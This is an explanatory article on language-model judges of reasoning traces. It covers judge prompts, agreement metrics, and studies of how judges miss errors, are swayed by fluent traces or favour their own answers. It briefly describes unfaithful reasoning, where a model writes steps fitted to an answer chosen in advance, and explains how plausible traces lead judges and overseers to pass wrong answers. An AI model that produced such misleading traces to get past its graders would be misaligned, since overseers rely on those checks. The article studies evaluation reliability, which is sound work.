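# Language models as judges of reasoning: dependence on the judge and the limits of pass/fail verdicts

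## How a language model grades another model's reasoning

A language model produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text so far. Given a mathematics problem, a current model usually writes out intermediate steps before its final answer or along with it. These steps are its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. To assess the steps, a researcher can read them, write a program that tests them, or have a second language model grade them. The second model is the judge, and the model that wrote the trace is the graded model. An external judge is a different model from the graded one, and often another company runs it.

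The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C). J is the judge, x is the item under evaluation, C is everything else the evaluator supplies (criteria, reference answers, worked examples) and ŷ is the verdict. In this basic setting the judge cannot run code or look anything up, so it has to rely on what it learned in training to settle whatever x and C leave open. The verdict also depends on J, so two judges can return different verdicts on the same trace under the same instructions.

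### From a trace to a score

A very small task is enough to follow the procedure. The problem is to reduce the fraction 16/64, and three traces come back:

- Trace A divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4.
- Trace B "cancels the sixes", striking out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, and gets 1/4.
- Trace C divides both numbers by 16, slips on 64/16, and gets 1/5.

Trace B reaches the right answer by luck. Striking out digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction, and the same method turns 26/64, which equals 13/32, into 2/4.

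To grade one of these traces, the evaluator first assembles a prompt containing the problem, the trace, the criteria and sometimes a reference solution (a known correct solution for comparison). The prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) became a common pattern. The prompt for grading a single answer instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, lists what to consider (accuracy, relevance, depth and so on), and marks where the answer begins and ends. It asks for a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets.

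A judge's explanation can change its verdict only if the explanation comes first, because each word a model writes depends on the words before it. Some designs ask for no explanation. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues told their judges to reply with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, includes one prompt that has the judge name the better of two responses without explanation, and another that has it write its own reference answer and analyse both responses before deciding.

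The double square brackets help the parser, a few lines of code, find the verdict in the judge's reply and turn it into a number. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), does the same with a different pattern. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the default instructions call for a reply containing "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and a regular expression (a search pattern for text) extracts the letter. Sometimes the judge's reply does not follow the format. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect then leaves the item unscored and does not ask again. An average over only the scored items therefore covers slightly fewer items than the graded model attempted. If the judge tends to miss the format on long or confused traces, the scored items are also not a random subset of those attempted.

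The last step is to average the grader's verdicts or ratings. With pass/fail verdicts, a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, so 730 passes in 1,000 items give an accuracy of 73%. MT-Bench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions, and a model's score is the mean of 160 ratings. Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, had a published score of 6.39. UK AISI rightly describes a model grader as "the measurement instrument", but the score alone doesn't show that GPT-4 gave the ratings.

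### One answer or two, with or without a reference

A judge can score one answer on its own or compare two, naming the better one or declaring a tie. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 15 for six models to 1,770 for sixty. Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won twice. Scoring single answers takes one call per answer, but they say it can miss small differences between answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparative results when the judge model changes.

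The single-answer format usually suits reasoning, since the question is whether a trace is sound. A judge comparing traces B and C side by side has to prefer one or call a tie, and neither outcome shows that both contain an error.

The reference solution matters because it lets the judge compare answers instead of working out for itself what a correct solution looks like. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, each in both orders, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference, even though the reference was an answer GPT-4 itself had written separately beforehand. Some commercial tools have a reference built into their design. OpenAI's *Graders* describes graders that compare an answer with a reference answer and return a grade between 0 and 1, though OpenAI is now withdrawing them.

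### Checking the answer and checking the reasoning

An answer check evaluates only the final answer. Sometimes a program can do this without a judge by comparing two strings, but it will reject correct answers written differently from the reference, such as "0.25" or "one quarter" when the reference is "1/4". Thakur and colleagues used judges to check answers to trivia questions with short reference answers.

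A reasoning check examines the steps that lead to the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a methods guide, argues that claims about a model's reasoning need evidence that the intermediate steps are correct, and it treats the correctness of the outcome separately from that of the trace. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, separates four things that "correct" can mean: groundedness (the step fits the facts in the question), validity (it follows logically), coherence (the trace includes what the reader needs at that point) and utility (the step helps to reach the answer). For example, a step that copies the fraction 16/64 as 16/46 is ungrounded, and striking out the sixes to simplify the fraction is invalid. A remark that 64 is a power of two is valid but may not be useful.

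If the checker makes no mistakes, the three traces come out as follows.

| Trace | Final answer | Answer check | Pass/fail reasoning check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: divides by 16 | 1/4 | correct | pass |
| B: cancels the sixes | 1/4 | correct | fail |
| C: divides by 16, slips on 64/16 | 1/5 | incorrect | fail |

The two checks disagree only about trace B, which reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning. An answer check cannot detect such traces, which are not rare on hard problems. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* cites a benchmark, ProcessBench, on which invalid traces with correct answers reach 51.8% for olympiad-level math problems.

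### Where the method came from

Two papers from 2023 gave the method its present form, though neither was mainly about reasoning. Before them, researchers graded free text with human raters or with overlap measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. In *G-EVAL*, first posted on 29 March 2023, Liu, Iter and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade summaries and dialogue without a reference text. They gave it a task description and a criterion such as coherence, had it write its own list of evaluation steps, and then had it fill in a form with a score from 1 to 5. On a standard set of news summaries, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, compared with 0.205 for the best ROUGE variant.

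MT-Bench followed in June, and Zheng and colleagues named the method "LLM-as-a-judge". They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert-level raters, mostly graduate students, on answers to open-ended questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 85% of first-turn comparisons, and the humans agreed with one another in 81%. That result did much to make the method respectable. However, it is weak evidence that a model can judge a proof, because it measured preferences between chat answers and only two of MT-Bench's eight categories cover mathematics and reasoning.

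The use of language models as judges has spread anyway, for practical reasons. Human grading is slow and expensive. Thakur and colleagues needed up to 75 hours of human work to annotate and analyse answers from nine models to 400 trivia questions, and a page of mathematics takes longer to read than a trivia answer. A model can grade thousands of items quickly, which matters most when grading has to run continuously while another model is in training. You and colleagues list among the current uses comparing models, providing reward signals for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and filtering machine-written training data. Many tasks, such as writing an essay, also have no reference answer to match. For a proof, the question already contains the statement to be proved, so only the steps can be graded.

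### Measuring agreement with human graders

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust, usually from human experts. Suppose experts read 100 traces and find 80 sound and 20 flawed. The judge passes 76 of the sound traces and 12 of the flawed ones.

Sensitivity is the share of truly good items that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad items that it fails.

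- Sensitivity: 76 of 80, or 95%.
- Specificity: 8 of 20, or 40%.

The judge and the experts agree on 84 traces, but a judge that passed every trace without reading it would agree with the experts on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible: κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), where "chance" is the agreement that two raters with these pass rates would reach at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

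- The experts pass 80% and the judge 88%, so chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.728.
- Kappa is (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) = 0.41. For the judge that passes everything it is 0.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges on tool-using agents, labels kappa values from 0.2 to 0.4 "fair", from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", and from 0.6 upwards "substantial". *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that kappa on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for all 21 judges it covered, so a judge with "85% agreement" has a kappa of about 0.48. On RewardBench, where the judge chooses between two responses, the average gap was only about 10 points, so no general rule converts raw agreement into kappa.

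Critics of kappa object that its chance term uses each rater's own pass rate, so a judge's leniency changes the baseline when it should count as disagreement. Thakur and colleagues dropped kappa for this reason and used Scott's pi, which assumes that both raters have the same pass rate. In the example, pi is 0.40, almost the same as kappa. They also found judges with more than 90% raw agreement whose overall scores for a model differed from the human scores by more than 10 points. This can happen when a judge's errors are mostly in the same direction. In the example, the judge's pass rate is 88%, compared with 80% for the experts.

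When a judge scores on a scale with more than two ordered values, plain kappa treats a small disagreement the same as a large one. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two scores, divides the weighted total by the total expected by chance, and subtracts the result from 1.

- A judge that gives 1, 1, 6 and 6 never matches exactly: plain kappa is 0, QWK is 0.95.
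- A judge that gives 0, 0, 7 and 0 matches three times out of four: plain kappa and QWK are both 0.50.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is useful when the judge gives scores and nobody has set a pass mark. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

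- Two correct traces score 0.9 and 0.6, two incorrect ones 0.7 and 0.2. The correct trace is ahead in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75.
- If the 0.6 were a 0.7, one pairing would be a tie, and AUROC would be 3.5/4, or 0.875.

AUROC measures ordering only. A judge that gave every correct trace 0.31 and every incorrect one 0.30 would score a perfect 1.

Each of these figures describes one judge on one set of items, and pass rates are often published without any of them. A pass rate alone doesn't show how much the result depends on the judge, such as how far the 88% would move if another model did the grading. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Traces B and C both count as zero in the average, though one uses a false method and the other contains a division mistake.

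## What a judge can and cannot check in a reasoning trace

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* separates groundedness, validity, coherence and utility, and each requires different work from a judge. For example, a trace might prove that n² + n is even for every integer n in three steps: n² + n equals n(n + 1), one of any two consecutive integers is even, and so the product is even.

- Groundedness: if the trace began "let n be a positive integer", the judge would have to go back to the question to notice that it also covers zero and the negative integers.
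- Validity: if the trace rewrote n² + n as n(n + 2), the judge would have to multiply out the bracket to see that the step doesn't follow.
- Coherence: the judge looks for something that isn't there. Without the line about consecutive integers, every remaining statement is still true, but the trace no longer shows why the product is even.
- Utility: the judge needs some idea of where the proof is going. The remark that n² is never negative is true and has no use here.

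A judge can check groundedness and validity from the written problem and solution. To check coherence and utility, it also needs an idea of what a full solution contains, either from a reference solution or by working one out. What counts as full also depends on the intended reader. A mathematician would accept the proof without the line about consecutive integers, but a school examiner might not, so two careful judges can disagree about coherence without either making a mistake.

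### The computation behind the answer

A trace can have all four properties and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Suppose two models write the same trace word for word, one by working through the steps and the other by settling on the answer first and writing steps to fit it. The judge receives identical input in both cases, so even a more capable judge would have no basis for treating them differently.

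*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which a biasing cue in the prompt flipped a model's answer while its stated reasoning stayed the same. To find such cases, researchers have to intervene on the graded model, for example by cutting its trace short or corrupting it and checking whether the answer changes. If the steps in a trace don't lead to the answer, the model probably reached it some other way, but even steps that lead to the answer may not be the ones the model used.

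Researchers who study judges often use "faithful" in a weaker sense. Mittal and Arike call a trace faithful if each step follows from the ones before it and no essential step is missing. A reader can check both in the text.

### Why checking can take as much skill as solving

A judge can confirm that 8,633 = 89 × 97 with one multiplication because the trace supplies the factors, which take longer to find. If a trace states that 8,641 is prime but shows no working, the judge has to do the missing work itself. The statement is true, but confirming it by ordinary trial division requires trying the 24 primes up to 89.

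Proofs written for people leave out many steps. In a hard proof, a sentence such as "it is easy to see that such an N exists" may hide the whole difficulty of the problem, and the judge then has to prove the claim or find a counterexample. A reference solution helps if the trace follows the same route, but otherwise the judge still has to do most of this work without it.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) argue in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that a model that struggles to tell whether a final answer is right is unlikely to assess the reasoning reliably, because it would have to verify many intermediate steps and notice subtle errors. They did not test this. The argument is stronger for passing a trace than for failing one, because a judge has to be right about every step to pass a trace. One invalid step is enough to fail it, so a judge can, without working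 out the fraction, reject a trace that cancels the sixes in 16/64.

### Detecting an error and locating it

Mittal and Arike measured how well judges find a single bad step. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K, a public collection of model-written mathematics solutions in which people had labelled each step, and used only solutions whose steps were all labelled positive. A language model then rewrote one step in each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The altered step lay between 30% and 90% of the way through, so a judge couldn't succeed by inspecting only the first or last line.

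Three models from 2025 served as judges. In one experiment, the judge saw the trace up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In another, it saw the whole trace and either gave the number of the faulty step or reported that there was none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tests on the unaltered solutions to count false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
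| One step: altered step rejected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| One step: sound step rejected | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole trace: some error reported in an altered trace | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole trace: altered step correctly named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole trace: some error reported in a sound trace | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

All three judges usually reported an error in an altered trace, but they named the right step in only 56% to 68% of cases. On average they named a step that was too early, perhaps because a judge picks the first step that looks suspicious. When a judge reported an error, the step it named was within two steps of the altered one 76% to 81% of the time, so a human reader can still use the report to find roughly where to look.

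For grading, the false alarms matter more than the misplaced step numbers. In a batch like the one in the previous section, with 80 sound traces and 20 flawed ones, o4-mini at these rates would fail about 19 of the flawed traces and 32 of the sound ones, so most of its failing verdicts would be wrong. Some of the alarms may be justified, since the people who labelled PRM800K could have missed errors, but they are unlikely to have missed them in 40% of the solutions. An evaluator who knows the false-alarm rate can use it to partly correct an average, but not to correct the verdict on a single trace.

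Checking one step at a time doesn't remove the problem, because small error rates add up. The median solution had 13 steps, and o4-mini wrongly rejected 10.4% of sound steps. If its mistakes were independent, a judge with that error rate would reject at least one step in about 76% of sound 13-step traces (1 − 0.896¹³ ≈ 0.76). Mistakes on the same trace are probably somewhat correlated, which would lower the figure.

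The altered steps that o4-mini missed contained fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught. It rejected 93% of the steps with a swapped number and 95% of those with a swapped operator, but 81% of the rewrites that changed more of the wording, though there were only 37 of these. A judge can recompute an equation but has less to test in a sentence such as "we just need to cancel the common terms". The results may therefore not carry over as well to traces about law, medicine or policy, which consist mostly of such sentences.

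### Missing steps

To test whether judges detect missing steps, Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and had the judges score its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps deleted, the three judges still gave average scores of 2.95 (GPT-4.1), 3.29 (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 2.91 (o4-mini), compared with a reference score of 2.17 for the same traces.

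GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores using the original solution and the deleted steps. This is a weakness, because GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges and there are no human scores to check it against. However, comparing GPT-4.1 with itself is informative even if its reference scores are inaccurate. It gave the same shortened traces an average of 2.17 when it had the original solution and the deleted steps, and 2.95 when it did not.

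The judges also did poorly at ranking traces by completeness. Their rank correlation with the reference scores never exceeded 0.33, and for DeepSeek-V3.1 it was about zero when only 10% of the steps were missing, because it gave almost every trace full marks. Mittal and Arike attribute this to judges treating a trace that reads smoothly as complete. Alternatively, a capable model may fill small gaps as it reads without registering them. Mittal and Arike used one fixed prompt for each task, so a better prompt might reduce the inflated scores.

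### Fluent reasoning and wrong answers

A trace can also make a judge worse at checking an answer. Tu and colleagues had ten models judge final answers, once with the answer alone and once with the answer preceded by its reasoning trace. They sampled 500 questions from each of four datasets, two of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, which counted as a rejection.

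On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the effect depended on which model had written the trace. Tu and colleagues report errors as a share of all answers. Dividing by the share of answers that were wrong gives the proportion of wrong answers that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers: alone | with trace | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers: alone | with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
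| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 81% | 30% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

When shown reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B, a small model, the weaker judge accepted many more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that they found and used mistakes in the reasoning. When the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, every judge accepted far more wrong answers than it did without traces. Tu and colleagues suspect that these traces are plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. If so, the problem could grow as graded models improve, unless judges improve at the same rate.

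Raw agreement with the correct labels can hide how many more wrong answers a judge passes when it sees reasoning traces. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. Qwen3-14B, acting as judge, passed 12 of the 30 wrong answers without traces and 28 with them. Its agreement still rose from 73% to 94%, because with traces it passed 99% of all the answers and most were correct. On a balanced set of 70 correct and 70 incorrect answers to harder problems, adding traces lowered the same judge's agreement from 80% to 56%.

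To separate the style of a trace from its content, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start, such as the statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 49% to 18% and Qwen3-14B's from 87% to 58%. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%, although 45% of the answers were correct, so it rejected almost every correct answer. The sentences had a smaller effect on most judges when placed at the end of the trace. Marking a trace down for irrelevant sentences is reasonable when a judge is checking the reasoning for utility, but it is an error when the judge is checking only the answer. The drop in pass rates shows that the verdicts depended partly on how smoothly the text read.

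The judges in this study gave their verdicts without first writing any analysis, which Tu and colleagues list as a limitation. The word "uncertain" may also have led cautious judges to reject answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected about a third of the correct answers on GSM8K, which is hard to explain by the difficulty of school arithmetic.

### How evaluators fail on reasoning about code

A judge of reasoning about code often needs facts from outside the prompt, in a repository or a library's documentation. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled CodeRQ-Bench, a set of 732 reasoning traces, labelled correct or incorrect, from tasks in writing code, summarising it and finding bugs. They ran three existing evaluators on it. SocREval prompts a language model to work through guiding questions, CaSE scores each step and averages the scores, and ReCEval uses a smaller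 model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

Li and colleagues found 1,069 cases where an evaluator's score did not match the label. In 709 of them, an incorrect trace received a high score, and in 360, a correct trace received a low one. If each evaluator scored every trace, the evaluators gave high scores to about 63% of the incorrect traces and low scores to 34% of the correct ones. These counts treat the midpoint of each evaluator's scale as the pass mark, so any evaluator that rarely uses the lower half of its scale looks lenient.

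They sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types:

- Unchecked evidence: the evaluator accepts a plausible claim, for example about what a library function returns, without looking it up. In 85% of these cases it missed an error.
- Ambiguous tasks: the task leaves something open, the trace confidently assumes one reading, and the evaluator doesn't object. In 77% of these cases it missed an error.
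- Poor aggregation: ReCEval takes the lowest step score, so one misjudged step can sink a sound trace, while CaSE's averaging can bury a fatal error among good steps. False alarms make up 75% of the cases.
- Self-written references: SocREval compares the trace with a reference that it generated itself. If both contain the same mistake, the trace passes. In 97% of these cases it missed an error.
- Misread code: ReCEval's model learned from ordinary prose and handles code badly. False alarms make up 91% of the cases, and all of them belong to ReCEval.

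The problem with self-written references is compatible with the small MT-Bench test in the previous section, where GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had its own earlier answer for comparison. A self-written reference helps when the judge can solve the problem but is distracted by the answer in front of it. When the judge can't solve the problem, the reference repeats the judge's error and makes the wrong verdict look better supported. Li and colleagues studied only the failures, so their figures don't show whether self-written references help or harm overall.

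A language model, GPT-5.2, diagnosed the mismatches and proposed the categories. Li and colleagues checked 65 of its diagnoses by hand and found 61 valid, so the diagnoses are reliable enough to show the broad pattern but less reliable for small differences between categories. A judge that was better at reading text could not eliminate all the mismatches caused by unchecked evidence. Li and colleagues' evaluator, VERA, gives the judge a web search tool for technical claims and uses a second call to penalise overconfidence on ambiguous tasks. They report AUROC gains of up to 0.26 over the existing evaluators.

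### Grading olympiad proofs

Long proofs combine most of these difficulties, and Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test set around them in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. Its human-made part, Trojan-Bench(H), uses the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). For each problem, they had a correct solution and a marking scheme that divides 7 points among parts of the proof. They picked a target grade at random and added flaws to the correct solution to lower it to that grade. The most common flaw was a gap in the logic, followed by a misapplied theorem and a conceptual error such as a wrong construction. An error in a fundamental step also lost points for the later steps that relied on it.

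Two experts graded each of the 48 solutions. They gave the same grade to 58% of solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, was 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues set the minimum QWK for judges at 0.70, a threshold from educational testing that they say is not a universal standard.

In the "full" setting, the judges received the problem, the damaged solution, the correct solution and the marking scheme. In the "blind" setting, they received only the problem and the damaged solution. Each judge graded each solution several times, usually 16, and Ospanov and colleagues scored the single gradings, their rounded average and their majority vote. The table gives the average QWK of single gradings for ten of the judges.

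| Judge | Full | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Repeated grading helped a little. The best result in the full setting was 0.69, from averaging 16 gradings by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the best in the blind setting was 0.53. Voting removes random variation but not an error that the judge makes every time. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 gradings agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions, but its majority grade was on average more than a point too high.

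Ospanov and colleagues attribute the low blind scores to the judge having to derive a correct solution before it can grade anything. That is probably part of the reason, but the experts' grades follow the marking scheme, and a blind judge doesn't know how the scheme divides the points. It could find and fully understand the error and still deduct three points where the scheme deducts five. The comparison also adds the correct solution and the marking scheme at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

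Of the 14 judge set-ups run in both settings, ten did better with the extra material and four did worse: GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.5-27B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-8B. Ospanov and colleagues examined individual cases from three of these models, which they class as smaller. The experts gave one solution to problem 6 a score of 0. Kimi-K2.5 gave it an average of 0.69 in the blind setting and listed six major faults, but in the full setting gave it 7 out of 7 on every attempt. In another case, GPT-5 mini described an inequality as "asserted without clear derivation" when grading blind and as "clear and valid" when it had the marking scheme.

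Their explanation is that a marking scheme splits the grading into separate questions, such as whether the solution uses Hall's theorem (a result about matching the members of two groups). A damaged solution still mentions the right theorems in the right order, so a judge that checks it against the scheme finds the listed items. A blind judge has to follow the argument because it has no scheme. The test makes this error unusually likely because each damaged solution started as a correct one. Solutions containing a model's natural mistakes may resemble the correct solution less closely.

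Ospanov and colleagues say that larger models don't have this problem, but one of their cases suggests otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro's majority grade was 6 for a solution to problem 6 that the experts gave 0. It identified the error in the initial definition and deducted the points for it, but then awarded full marks for two later steps that depended on that definition.

They also propose a grading method, MABGrader, to address this failure. The judge model writes a defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7, then rates how fair the defences are. An algorithm assigns most of the 16 rating rounds to the grades that look most promising. Compared with a single grading, this raised Gemini 3 Pro from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B from 0.33 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better with it than with the best majority vote (0.66 for both). They tuned the method on the same 48 solutions, so these results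 may be slightly inflated. The method also needs the correct solution and the marking scheme, so it can't run in the blind setting.

These results come from 48 solutions to six problems. For an ordinary correlation of 0.65 on 48 independent items, the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.79, but the solutions here include several damaged versions of the same proof, which are not independent. The study is therefore too small to show that a judge at 0.69 is worse than the experts at 0.76, or to rank judges a few hundredths apart. The standard deviations that Ospanov and colleagues report measure variation across repeated gradings of the same solutions, not variation from the choice of solutions. The gap between GPT-4o at 0.06 and the experts is far too large for the small sample to explain.

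### How far better judges and references help

Defenders of language-model judges can point to how much these results vary. Reasoning before grading makes a large difference. In the full olympiad setting, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.61 with reasoning and 0.29 without it, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.23 without it. The judges in Tu and colleagues' study could not reason before grading, so their results may be close to a worst case. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5 is far ahead of GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

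Judges can exceed the minimum of 0.70. Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 200 damaged proofs, and on this larger set DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 0.77 in the full setting and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.75. These proofs are easier to grade, and their trusted grades are the ones Opus was aiming for when it produced them, though experts who checked a sample of 50 agreed well with those grades (QWK 0.78). The newest judges in the study date from April 2026, so it does not show how more recent models would do.

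References help most judges, but they exist mainly for problems that someone has already solved. Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't extend to reviewing new theorems, where a reliable check would be most useful. When they trained Qwen3.5-9B on the automatically damaged proofs, its QWK rose from 0.02 to 0.35 in the full setting but only from 0.06 to 0.07 in the blind one. The model learned to apply a marking scheme, but there is little sign that it learned to find errors without one.

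Some evidence also suggests that checking can be easier than solving, at least for short factual answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered only 46% of the Natural Questions items correctly. When later given its own answers without the reasoning, it rejected 82% of the wrong ones and accepted 78% of the correct ones. When given the same answers with its reasoning, it rejected only 6% of the wrong ones.

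## Errors the judge shares with the graded model, and how far they can be corrected

Suppose 80 of 100 traces are sound and 20 are flawed. A judge that errs at random on a tenth of each kind passes 72 sound traces and 2 flawed ones, a pass rate of 74%. A second judge recognises every sound trace but would itself make the mistakes in 12 of the flawed ones, so it passes those too, for a pass rate of 92%. The two judges have similar raw agreement with the correct verdicts (90% and 88%), but a majority vote over repeated gradings helps only the first, because the second passes the same 12 flawed traces every time.

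Shared errors can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. Model A repeats 15 of the judge's mistakes and gets credit for them, so it scores 95. Model B repeats only 10 and scores 90, although it is the better model. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on questions with two possible answers when every graded model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fit that condition exactly. Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, to grade the ten leading models, and the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

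### When a judge grades its own answers

A model that grades its own work is the extreme case of a judge sharing errors with the graded model. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues called a judge's tendency to favour its own answers "self-enhancement bias", though most later papers use the term "self-preference". A model that is usually right should usually choose its own answer, so choosing it often does not prove bias. On essays or chat replies, it is hard to tell bias from a justified preference.

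*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 MMLU questions and a set of programming tasks. Eleven open models acted as judges. Each compared its own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders, and replied with one letter to pick the better answer or declare a tie. The useful comparisons are those with exactly one correct answer. The table gives results for four of the judges on MATH500, averaged over the seven opponents.

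| Judge | Own answer was correct, when the judge chose it | Judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 86.2% |

Strong models were mostly justified in preferring their own answers. Models that solved more problems also judged better, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. But Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time when it was wrong and the other model was right.

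Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models show more harmful self-preference when they err. On MATH500, the evidence comes mainly from the Qwen models, since the four Llama judges stayed between 30% and 39% regardless of size. Qwen2.5-72B's 86% is an average of seven figures, five of which are exactly 100%. Weak opponents rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so each of those five is probably based on only a few problems. The figure against GPT-4o was 53%.

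A judge that picks its own wrong answer may be unable to recognise a correct solution to a problem it got wrong, and may do the same when another model wrote the wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's answers, where self-preference is impossible. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant against this baseline, but they accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference, measured in probability.

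A false pass raises the pass rate equally whether it comes from favouritism or from inability, but the remedy depends on the cause. Using an external judge removes a model's favouritism towards its own text, but a judge that fails on the same problems as the graded model will still pass the same mistakes.

Letting the judge reason before it decides helps with both. In Chen and colleagues' tests on MATH500, step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answer from 57% to 19%, and Llama-3.3-70B's rate from 34% to 21%. The effect was smaller on MMLU, where Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 73% to 68%, perhaps because more reasoning doesn't supply a missing fact. Versions of these models trained to write long reasoning traces did better in most cases. However, they also wrote their own answers, so their figures cover a different set of mistakes.

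Measuring self-preference is harder without an answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores with those of three other language models, used as "gold" judges. If the gold judges share the judge's preferences, the comparison will understate the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests why they might. Compared with human raters, language-model judges gave higher ratings to text with low perplexity, meaning text that is more predictable to the model, whether or not they had written it. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should also favor text from other models that write in a similar way.

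### When the graded model resembles the judge

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Their measure of resemblance had to account for accuracy, because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. The measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), corrects for this with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. It counts different wrong answers as disagreement and calculates observed agreement from the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

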